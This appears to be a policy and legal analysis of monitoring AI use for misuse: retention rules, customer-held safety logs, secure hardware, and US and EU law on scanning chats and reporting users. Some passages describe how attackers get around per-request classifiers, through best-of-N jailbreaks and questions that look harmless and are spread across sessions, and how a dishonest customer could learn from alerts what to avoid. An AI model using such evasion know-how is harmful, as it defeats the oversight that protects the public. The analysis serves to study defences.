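The third question of the proportionality test is whether a less intrusive measure would work about as well. The least intrusive way to monitor AI use is probably to check each request automatically, answer it and delete it at once. Businesses with zero data retention (ZDR) had roughly this arrangement until June 2026. Anthropic then refused it for its new, most capable models because attackers can spread their work over many requests. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced an alternative in which software looks for patterns across requests but the customer keeps the text.

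### What immediate deletion misses

Even under ordinary ZDR, Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers, and it may also keep the text where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. But these classifiers examine each request separately.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each variation has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Examining only the successful request may reveal nothing, because the safeguards already failed to stop it, but the attack is obvious in a log of all 300.

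Other attacks may contain no forbidden request. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, describes a hypothetical user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real hacking operation with about 50 targets. One AI agent handed parts of the work to others, and it saved stolen credentials for use in later sessions.

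A developer could keep the classifier scores and delete the text. Scores might be enough to catch the 300 variations, because the failed attempts would leave a burst of high scores. They would be much less useful in Houze's example, where each question might score low and only the content connects the two. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behavior over time unless it stores some information.

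### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and replies for at least 30 days on what it calls Covered Models, whichever cloud platform the customer uses. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to the 5.2 versions of both, which Anthropic added on November 9. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already kept, and businesses could still use older models with zero data retention (ZDR).

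By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags it, and each access goes into a log they cannot alter. The log deters snooping only if someone checks it, so it helps that eligible businesses can get access logs of their own. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires longer storage.

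Many businesses objected anyway. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. This overstates the law, because the regulation allows storage under certain conditions. But a business that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all its customers and update its contracts, as Anthropic later acknowledged.

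In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic said the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one, but was "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests." The following week, on August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it said would let it keep offering ZDR. Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1.

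Both systems are now in use, though not by every business. OpenAI began a phased rollout to API customers on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyer's guide from the consultancy Convective. OpenAI's API documentation now cites the technical white paper the company had promised. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS had entered public beta by November 24. It works on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, and support for Microsoft's cloud is still to come.

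In the meantime, Anthropic has let eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR in their own internal applications. This weakens the claim that storing everyone's conversations is essential, because these customers have had access to some of Anthropic's most capable models without the stored record that the rule was meant to guarantee. Anthropic could reply that it chooses these customers carefully and can withdraw the arrangement if they misuse it. But then vetting is a less intrusive alternative to storing data, at least for some customers.

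Anthropic's explanation of the rule also gives no reason for choosing 30 days rather than 10 or 90. The EU's highest court criticized the 2006 data retention directive partly because its storage period did not depend on how useful the records were. Anthropic could answer the same criticism by publishing how far back its investigators had to look in confirmed cases. A short period might be enough for hacking, but even 90 days of logs could be too little to detect a year-long weapons project.

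### Private Safety Processing step by step

Suppose an employee of a bank asks an OpenAI model how to get past a firewall. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and Convective's guide together describe roughly the following process:

1. The model answers, and automated checks examine the exchange by itself.
2. If a classifier refers the exchange for further checking, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and reply and writes them to the bank's own cloud storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the bank must not set its storage to delete it sooner.
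3. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to the record's location, but no copy. If the bank has switched on its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot open the record.
4. Automated systems examine related exchanges together. They look for patterns such as repeated attempts to defeat the safeguards or coordination between accounts.
5. If they find a risk, the bank receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.
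6. The bank investigates using its own records. If it wants to appeal or explain legitimate work, it can choose to share the relevant conversations with OpenAI.

"Zero data retention" is a confusing name because it is accurate only about OpenAI, and a record of the employee's question may exist elsewhere for a month. The change still matters for privacy, because a hacker who broke into OpenAI would not find the text there, and a court that wanted it would have to ask the bank.

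Because of the sampling rule, the bank also stores some exchanges that nobody suspects, yet sampling is a poor way to catch an attack made of harmless-looking questions. Suppose an attacker asks ten such questions, no classifier refers any of them, and the system samples 5 percent of exchanges at random. The chance that it stores two or more of the ten is about 9 percent. If the automated check works only from stored exchanges, it would usually have too few of the questions to connect them. A higher sampling rate would catch more of these attacks, but it would also store more innocent conversations.

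### OpenAI's other two arrangements

OpenAI has two other arrangements for business customers, with similar names but very different effects on privacy.

| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Can OpenAI's staff read it? |
|---|---|---|
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer | No, unless the customer shares it |
| Private Retention | OpenAI, in encrypted logs | Only if the law requires it |
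| Safety Retention | OpenAI, if a classifier flags it | Yes |

OpenAI can, with written notice, replace zero data retention (ZDR) with Private Retention for particular models and customers. Flagged content and a sample of requests may then stay on OpenAI's systems for automated review. The exception for legal requirements suggests that OpenAI could open these logs in some circumstances, so customers have less protection than if they kept the text themselves.

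OpenAI can impose Safety Retention when this is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity." Safety Retention is the most intrusive of the three for the customer concerned, but it is also the most like an ordinary police search, because it starts with a reason to investigate a particular customer and doesn't affect the others. OpenAI decides for itself whether the reason is good enough. It also promises to notify the customer in advance, which is fair to an innocent business but gives a guilty one time to switch providers.

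Under all three arrangements, OpenAI still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that a person can review them. ZDR also doesn't cover every feature. For example, files that a customer uploads through the API can remain in storage until the customer deletes them.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards differ

Under EFS, the customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copy after the transfer. Automated systems analyze a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen customer credentials and serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities.

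When the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. According to Pogorelec, the Safety Case contains no prompts or replies, so the customer's security team has to compare it with the conversations in its own storage. Employees of Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read those conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider rather than Anthropic runs the safeguards, and the data stays within the provider's environment.

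OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert. In its announcement, Anthropic describes only alerts sent to the customer, and it doesn't describe an appeal procedure. Customers may not need one to dismiss a mistaken alert that only they receive, but they will if Anthropic ever restricts their account.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers now have to provide their own staff to review alerts. A large bank already employs people who investigate misconduct, but a small biotechnology company may have nobody who can tell a dangerous experiment from an ordinary one, except perhaps the scientist who triggered the alert.

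The effect on employees' privacy is also mixed, and depends on the employer's access rules. Both companies designed their systems to protect the customer's confidential information. An employee who has told a work chatbot about a pregnancy or a drinking problem might rather it were read by a stranger at Anthropic than by their employer.

### What secure hardware can prove

Encryption protects a stored conversation, but a classifier can't read the text until it is decrypted, and the customer then has to trust whoever runs the computer. A trusted execution environment reduces the trust needed. The processor hides this protected area of memory from the machine's other software, including the operating system, so an administrator who logs in to the server sees only encrypted data.

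The customer can use remote attestation to check what is running in the protected area before allowing it to read anything:

1. The processor computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the program in the protected area.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The customer's computer verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of a program the customer has approved.
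4. If the two match, it releases the key that decrypts the conversations.

Attestation proves that a genuine chip is running a particular program, but not that the program works well. If the approved classifier wrongly flags half of all virologists, attestation guarantees only that this classifier is the one running. It also doesn't limit what the program sends out, so someone has to read the code to confirm that an alert contains a category and a severity rating but no quotation from the conversation.

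That creates a dilemma, because a company that published its misuse classifiers would help attackers practice evading them. An independent auditor could inspect each version in confidence and publish only its hash. But every update changes the hash, so the auditor would have to work as fast as the company's engineers. Otherwise customers would have to choose between an old, audited classifier and a new one that nobody outside the company had seen.

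The chip can also fail. In October 2025, a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys from current processors using less than $1,000 of equipment. An operator with such a key could fake the proof, which is a serious weakness because the technology is supposed to guard against the operator, among others.

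In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on such systems, argues that they provide stronger guarantees than a company's policy alone, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned trusted execution environments when it announced its new system. Without one, customers who hold their own keys can still block access to stored records, but they must rely on contracts, audits and the company's word for assurance that only software sees the text during a check.

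### When the customer is the attacker

Sending alerts to the customer works well if the wrongdoer is someone else. A bank wants to know if a thief has stolen its password, and a company wants to know if an employee is secretly writing malware. But a company set up to develop a weapon can ignore its own alerts, or use them to learn which questions to avoid.

This danger is realistic. The banned platform that supplied Claude to virologists in unsupported countries got access partly through a service with zero data retention (ZDR). Its operator would have been unlikely to investigate its own users if Anthropic had sent it a Safety Case.

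OpenAI's design handles this problem better than EFS does, as publicly described, because OpenAI also gets an alert and can suspend the account without the customer's cooperation. It can also impose Safety Retention. A dishonest customer might delete the records from its own storage, but OpenAI should at least be able to tell from its index that something is missing. But the category and severity of an alert are weak evidence if OpenAI later needs to show the police what the customer was planning.

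Vetting is therefore essential to both systems. OpenAI has to approve each business for ZDR and makes it responsible for ensuring that its users follow the rules. Such checks work better for an established hospital than for a new company that resells access to thousands of strangers. A reseller's users may be dangerous even if the reseller is honest, and the reseller loses money whenever it bans one. Anthropic's 30-day rule is easier to justify for resellers like this than for a bank, provided Anthropic first tries to find out which kind of customer it has.

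### Checking whether a flag is correct

When misuse is very rare, most flags wrongly implicate innocent customers even after two good automated checks, so someone has to read the flagged conversations before acting on them. Under EFS with fully automated review and ZDR with Private Safety Processing, only the customer's own staff can read them.

OpenAI's software might flag a security firm because its ordinary work resembles hacking. If OpenAI suspends the firm based on a category and a severity rating, the firm can clear itself by sending in the conversations. But the conversations may describe weaknesses in clients' networks that the firm has promised to keep secret. A lawyer with privileged documents would face the same choice between losing the account and breaking a confidence. The appeal is voluntary, but a business that depends on the model may feel it has no alternative.

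A customer may also dismiss a correct flag because its managers are embarrassed, fear losing access, or don't recognize the danger, and nobody outside the company would find out. Gogia expected verifying alerts to be the hard part of Private Safety Processing, because the security industry has long worked with derived signals.

An outside reviewer could help with both kinds of error. OpenAI or Anthropic could agree with each customer on an independent expert, bound to secrecy, who would read only the flagged exchanges and report whether they showed serious misuse. One more person would see a few conversations, but this would be much less intrusive than giving the developer everyone's conversations for 30 days. An innocent firm could also appeal without showing its clients' secrets to the developer.

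### Apple's plan to scan photos

These designs assume that the main intrusion occurs when a person reads a conversation. Many privacy advocates disagree, arguing that automated inspection of private material is surveillance even if no person looks at it.

The argument became widely known in August 2021, when Apple announced a form of client-side scanning, which inspects files on the user's own device. An iPhone would compute a fingerprint of each photo before uploading it to iCloud, compare the fingerprint with a list of known child abuse images, and attach the encrypted result to the photo. Apple could not read any results until an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then check the images before Apple reported the user. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at one in a trillion per year.

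Critics mostly accepted the goal but objected that once phones could search for items on one list, a government could pressure Apple to add other items, such as banned political images. Users would not know, they argued, because the list contained only unreadable fingerprints. Apple promised to refuse such demands and to use only entries from at least two child-safety organizations in different countries. Within weeks, programmers had produced two different pictures with the same fingerprint, although Apple said a second check would catch such errors. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. The next year, an Apple executive adopted much of the critics' argument, warning that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

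Part of this objection is weaker for chatbots. Apple wanted to inspect content on people's own phones, whereas an AI model has to process a user's words to answer them. A classifier on the same servers therefore gives the company's machines no access they didn't already have.

Function creep, however, is a greater danger here than with Apple's system, which could recognize only copies of images on a list. A misuse classifier can search for any subject its developer can describe, so a developer could add criticism of the government without changing anything users see. Keeping the text in the customer's storage would not remove this danger, because an alert that names a person's account could harm them even without the text.

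Customer-controlled storage also does little for people who avoid lawful questions because they fear being flagged. A narrow, public list of what the software looks for would help them more than any encryption scheme. Anthropic has named several things EFS searches for, but it introduced them with the word "including," so customers can't be sure what else it searches for.

### What consumers could get

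Neither system covers consumers. OpenAI's ZDR controls exclude Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts, and Anthropic keeps consumers' conversations under its ordinary rules. One reason is that few individuals have a cloud storage account for safety records or a security team to read alerts. Another is that a business can assign someone other than the suspect to investigate, whereas an individual attacker would receive the alert about his own conversation and hold the only key to the evidence.

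Copying the business design would therefore fail, but the present consumer design could still be improved. Some of the protections Anthropic introduced with its 30-day rule do not depend on who the user is. A company could keep a log, which nobody can alter, of each time an employee opens a consumer's chat, and let an outside auditor inspect the log.

A more ambitious design would encrypt the records the company keeps for safety so that opening one required both the company's key and one held by an independent body. When software flagged a conversation, the body would examine the alert and unlock the conversation if the evidence was strong enough. Apple's 30-match threshold similarly made early access technically impossible, not just against the rules. A threshold of 30 flags would be far too high for a biological weapon, but the body could make an exception for a single very serious alert.

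Luca, the German contact-tracing app, required two keys to unlock its data, but this did not protect the data because one keyholder misled the other. The independent body would therefore need to see the alert itself, rather than the company's description of it, and have the power to refuse access.

A split key would protect only the records kept for safety. Companies also store consumers' chats so that people can return to them, and the company could still open those copies unless it encrypted them separately. Users who delete their chats would gain the most, since the safety record might then be the only copy left.

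## What the law permits, requires and forbids

No law in the United States or the European Union clearly requires AI companies to search users' conversations for weapons plans, and none bans it outright. American law gives companies wide freedom to look at conversations and somewhat less freedom to share them. European law requires a justification for each use. In both places, a government that ordered the searches would face legal obstacles that a company acting on its own does not.

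### Reading and disclosing chats under US law

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of messages in transit. One part of it, the Stored Communications Act (SCA), protects messages stored on a provider's servers.

If someone asks ChatGPT how to grow a dangerous bacterium and a classifier flags the chat, OpenAI can probably read it lawfully. The SCA punishes unauthorized access to stored messages, but a provider can authorize its own staff. The ban on interception doesn't apply if a party to the communication consents. OpenAI could argue that the user consented by accepting its terms, or that OpenAI is itself a party because the user was writing to its model. Other exceptions cover a provider's ordinary course of business and the steps it must take to run its service or protect its rights and property. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto,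 2025) notes that it is often doubtful whether consent through a privacy policy is legally sufficient, but that companies have significant latitude to monitor when their service requires it.

The law makes it harder to give the chat to the police. The U.S. Code's *Chapter 121*, which contains the Stored Communications Act (SCA), bars a provider from knowingly giving the government a customer's messages or account records unless an exception applies, and four exceptions could matter here.

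| Exception | Condition | Fit with a flagged weapons chat |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The user has lawfully agreed | Depends on whether accepting the terms counts |
| Service and self-protection | The provider must disclose the chat to run its service or protect its rights or property | Better for an attack on the provider than for a plot against strangers |
| Accidental discovery | The provider found the message inadvertently and it appears to concern a crime | Weak, because the provider built a classifier to find such messages |
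| Emergency | The provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay | Strong for an attack planned for tomorrow, weaker for a project that needs another year |

The emergency exception allows a company to report but doesn't require it to. It is also hard to apply to biological weapons, because the best time to stop a weapon is long before anyone can use it, when a company can't easily argue that disclosure is urgent. To report a slow weapons project, a company would probably have to rely on consent.

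### Whether the SCA covers chatbots

Congress wrote the SCA for services that carry electronic messages or store and process data for the public. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that AI companies provide such services. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the data that passes between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though the recipient is a computer. On this view, the model's replies get the same protection as the user's prompts. A federal warrant served on OpenAI cited the SCA, which suggests that the government agrees, but Pfefferkorn cautions that the agent may have reused a template. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* also predicts that courts will apply the SCA, but notes that no reported decision has directly addressed a conversation between one person and a chatbot.

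A California case threatens this view. A man accused of murdering his brother sought the brother's messages from Snap and Meta, which said the SCA barred disclosure. In 2024 the California Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the SCA's limits don't apply to companies that can access and use customers' information for their own business purposes. The California Supreme Court took up the case, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025) lists it as pending.

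If the ruling stands and other courts follow it, the SCA's restrictions on disclosure might not apply to a company that trains on its users' chats. The major developers train on consumers' chats by default, so consumers would then lose legal protection that business customers might keep.

### Whether the police need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, may protect chats even if the SCA does not. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company, such as their bank. The Supreme Court narrowed this doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which involved 127 days of phone location records, and went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), the Court held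 6–3 in *Chatrie* that the police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location data through a geofence warrant, which they use to find out from a company who was near a certain place at a certain time.

Chats differ from location data, however, and Best Lawyers argues that the better precedent for prompts is *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which a federal appeals court required a warrant for emails held by a provider. A prompt resembles an email because the user wrote it and entrusted it to a company. But *Warshak* binds only the courts in one region, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), published eight weeks before *Chatrie*, reported that apparently no federal court had ruled on the privacy of chat histories. A panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* suggested that users who rely on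 third-party plug-ins might have a weaker privacy claim because more companies can see their data.

Requiring a warrant leaves open how broad the warrant may be. When US investigators of child sex crimes tried to identify a ChatGPT user from prompts, their warrant described an exchange that few others were likely to have had, in which the user asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. A warrant for everyone who asked about nerve agents would be much closer to a general search.

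Pfefferkorn expects lawsuits over how *Chatrie* applies to AI, and urges companies to resist overbroad demands in the meantime. After Google began complying with geofence warrants, they grew to make up more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the US. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. An AI company has the same option only if it can do without a central, searchable store of chats, and not having one makes it harder to monitor across conversations.

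### The duty to report child abuse material

Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, an online provider that obtains actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that forwards reports to the police. The duty also covers child sex trafficking and attempts to entice a minor. If an offense involving abuse material appears to be only planned or imminent, the provider may report it but doesn't have to.

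The provider decides how much identifying information to include in a report and must preserve the report's contents for a year. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 for a first knowing and willful failure to report, and up to $1 million for a later one. Police may disclose what they receive only for purposes listed in the law, such as prosecution.

The statute explicitly imposes no duty to monitor users or scan their messages, so providers can easily avoid reporting by not looking. De Mello Barreto compares this with encryption, which prevents Meta from finding abuse material in WhatsApp messages. An AI company could similarly move its models onto users' own devices, where it would not see how they are used.

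A similar law for catastrophic misuse would have to define "actual knowledge" to mean that a trained reviewer has found a serious plan. If an unreviewed flag counted as knowledge, a company afraid of large fines would report thousands of innocent people.

### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment does not apply to a private company that searches on its own initiative. If the company then gives the police what it found, the private search doctrine allows officers to look at the same material without a warrant. Two cases about child abuse images show the doctrine's limits.

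In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter matched one of four images attached to an email with a known abuse image. AOL sent the whole email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and all four attachments. A federal appeals court ruled that NCMEC was a government entity or was acting as the government's agent, because federal law gives it special powers and duties. The analyst also went further than AOL had, because nobody at AOL had opened the email and the filter had not identified the other three images. But the courts eventually let prosecutors use the evidence because investigators had acted in good faith.

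In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments with images that Google employees had previously viewed and classified. Google reported the attachments without anyone there opening them, and a police officer then opened them without a warrant. The appeals court held that this violated the Fourth Amendment because the officer learned more than Google had known. Two other appeals courts had ruled the opposite way in similar cases, partly because such matches are extremely reliable.

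A misuse classifier is much less reliable than image matching because it estimates whether a new conversation is dangerous, rather than matching it to something a person has already seen. If police need a warrant to open a matched image, the case for requiring one is at least as strong for a chat that only software has flagged. If a company's reviewer has already read the chat, *Wilson* is less of an obstacle to police reading the same part, but opening the rest of the account would be a further search. Human review therefore affects both what police may do and how many innocent people the company reports.

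The private search doctrine does not apply if the government ordered the company to search. Appeals courts have upheld the duty to report abuse material because providers can choose not to look for it. The court in *United States v. Rosenow*, which de Mello Barreto quotes, wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching." A law requiring AI companies to scan every chat would probably make those scans government searches of every user, without a warrant or any suspicion. If courts found the searches unconstitutional, prosecutors might be unable to use the evidence, which could make attackers harder to convict than under voluntary monitoring.

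The government could defend a monitoring law under the "special needs" doctrine. In 1989, the Supreme Court treated railroads' drug tests as government searches, including some that federal safety rules allowed but did not require. It upheld the tests under this doctrine because their purpose was to prevent accidents. The same defense failed in the Charleston case. A law requiring companies to detect and block help with biological weapons would therefore have a better chance than one requiring them to find suspects for the FBI.

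Congress might also require companies to keep records without ordering them to search. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep customer records and report certain transactions. De Mello Barreto argues that AI chats may need stronger protection because they expose intimate thoughts, and suggests limiting automated scans to predefined signs of catastrophic risk, deleting data after a fixed period, and barring the police from using it to investigate lesser crimes, such as tax fraud.

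### One conversation under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to American companies that offer services to people in the EU. Suppose a pharmacy student in Lyon asks Claude how nerve agents act on the body, and mentions that she takes medicine for epilepsy. A classifier wrongly flags the chat, and Anthropic stores it.

Purpose limitation means the company must collect a user's data for specific, stated purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Answering her question and checking it for misuse are two purposes, so the company should tell her about both. Before using the chat for anything else, the company has to consider how closely the new purpose is related to the original ones, what she could expect, how sensitive the data is and how the new use might affect her. Correcting the classifier that flagged the chat is closely related to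 safety monitoring, but choosing advertisements is not.

A company needs a legal basis for each purpose it uses a person's chats for. It can answer a user's question because it has a contract with her. For safety monitoring, its most likely basis is legitimate interests, which has three conditions: the interest must be lawful and real, the company must need the data to pursue it, and the user's rights must not outweigh it. Preventing people from using its model to make weapons is a strong interest. Keeping a user's chat for two years after a reviewer has cleared it would be much harder to defend, because a chat flagged by mistake no longer helps prevent misuse.

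It is less clear whether a company may monitor chats to help the police. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's highest court held that a private company cannot, in principle, treat detecting crimes for the authorities as its own legitimate interest, because this is unrelated to its commercial activity. According to the GDPR's preamble, however, reporting a possible crime in an individual case can be a legitimate interest. A company that finds a planned attack while protecting its product therefore has a stronger legal case than one that collects chats to supply the police with leads. It might also rely on the need to protect someone's life, or on a legal duty to report if one applies.

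Information about the student's epilepsy is health data, which the GDPR prohibits companies from using unless a special exception applies. Legitimate interests are not one of the exceptions. The company could ask for explicit consent, but accepting general terms is unlikely to qualify. Another exception covers a substantial public interest, but it requires a basis in EU or national law, and no EU law was written to authorize this kind of monitoring. In the Meta case, the court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the prohibition applies to the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item.

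Read strictly, this could make it unlawful to store many consumer chats for safety, because people often mention their health in them. A narrow law that authorized monitoring for catastrophic misuse, with limits on storage and access, would solve the problem better than asking users to consent to vague terms.

### Europe's ban on general monitoring

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, prohibits governments from imposing a general duty on intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to look for signs of illegal activity. It doesn't stop a company from scanning voluntarily.

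The DSA also requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information suggesting that someone has committed, is committing or is likely to commit a crime that threatens a person's life or safety. This covers far more than the American duty to report child abuse material, since it includes planned murders and terrorist attacks. Like the American duty, it applies only to what the company happens to learn.

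Whether either rule applies to chatbots depends largely on whether a chatbot is a hosting service, which the DSA defines as one that stores information provided by users at their request. Users' saved prompts and uploaded files fit this definition fairly well, but the model's replies fit less well because the company's system produces them. One could also argue that storage is incidental to a service whose main purpose is to generate answers. OpenAI publishes EU user numbers for ChatGPT's search feature under the DSA, but a search engine is not necessarily a hosting service.

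If a chatbot is a hosting service under the DSA, its provider must report threats to life, but governments cannot order the provider to monitor everyone. If the chatbot is neither a hosting service nor another intermediary, the provider has no DSA duty to report, but users also lose the DSA's ban on compulsory general monitoring. The EU Charter would still protect them, and courts applying it have already rejected giving authorities general access to the content of communications.

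### California and the EU's AI Act

Laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) focus more on developers and their models than on individual users. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

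California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the law's definition of a critical safety incident generally requires actual harm, except when a model deceives its developer. SB 53 would therefore probably not require a report if a company stopped a user from designing a pathogen before anyone was hurt.

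SB 53 doesn't expressly require usage monitoring either. But large developers can face penalties under it for failing to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a company that promises monitoring in its framework may have to carry it out. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has since signed SB 813, which provides for independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors.

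The EU's AI Act requires more continuous attention from developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce systemic risks and track and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could start fining developers for breaches in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how developers can comply. It calls for monitoring after release and suggests methods including user feedback, rewards for finding flaws, watching public forums and privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs. A company could therefore do much of this work through aggregate analysis, without opening individual chats. The GDPR still applies to any personal data it collects.

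### The bills in Congress

Three major federal proposals were under discussion in early December 2026, and none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | Status | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards and emergency orders to halt a model |
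| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Proposed in the House | Evaluations by independent organizations, without binding federal safety standards |

Despite its name, the MONITOR Act is mainly about licensing models. Hashim and colleagues describe no duty to monitor users in any of the three bills. The original FRONTIER Act, from July, came closest to one. That version would require the largest developers to hire an outside organization to judge whether their "risk-monitoring" and other measures reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). An assessor could reasonably want to know how well a company detects dangerous users.

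A regulator with the power to approve model releases could make monitoring compulsory in practice even if the statute did not mention it. If the Commerce Department required a developer to scan every chat and report suspects before it would approve a model with biology capabilities, a defendant could argue that the government had ordered the search, as it had in the railroad case. The department could reduce this risk by setting a standard for how well the model must resist helping with weapons and letting the company choose whether to meet it through better refusals, vetting users or monitoring.

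## Reporting users to the police

An AI company that believes a user is planning violence can often report the person to the police, but American and Canadian law mostly leaves the decision to the company. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore set their own thresholds for reporting. A company with a high threshold may fail to report someone who goes on to kill, but a low threshold will lead the police to question many people who were only angry, and other users may stop confiding in the chatbot.

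### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that the conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. Some OpenAI employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police. Its policy at the time required signs of "credible and imminent planning," and it decided the messages did not meet that standard. It banned the account but did not tell the police.

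On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, shot and killed eight people, six of them under 14, and then herself. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack. Once her name was public, it discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account after the ban and gave that account to investigators too.

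David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said that OpenAI had an opportunity to notify the authorities and potentially prevent the killings. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented them. The attack came eight months after the ban. Police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned to their owner. A report from OpenAI might have made officers look at the guns again, or it might have led to another visit that did not prevent the attack.

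The ban probably did little for anyone's safety, because she was able to replace the account and OpenAI could not follow what she wrote next until it connected the two accounts. When a company bans a user for planning violence and tells nobody, it protects its product more than the public.

### OpenAI's revised criteria

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's new approach to police referrals in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26, two days after a meeting with several ministers. OpenAI had already loosened its criteria "several months ago," with advice from experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement. Its staff can now refer a user to the police if they see a risk of imminent violence, even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases.

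In the letter, OpenAI also made new promises to set up a direct contact with Canadian police, get better at catching banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag violence.

According to O'Leary, OpenAI would report Van Rootselaar's first account if it found it today. This claim is hard to evaluate because the company made it after learning what she had done. A fairer test would be to give reviewers every account that OpenAI banned for violence in June 2025, without telling them which one was the killer's, and count how many they would refer under the new criteria. The new criteria would be a great improvement if reviewers picked out five accounts, including hers, but if they picked out 5,000, the police would have had little reason to pay special attention to hers.

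### The former Goldman Sachs analyst

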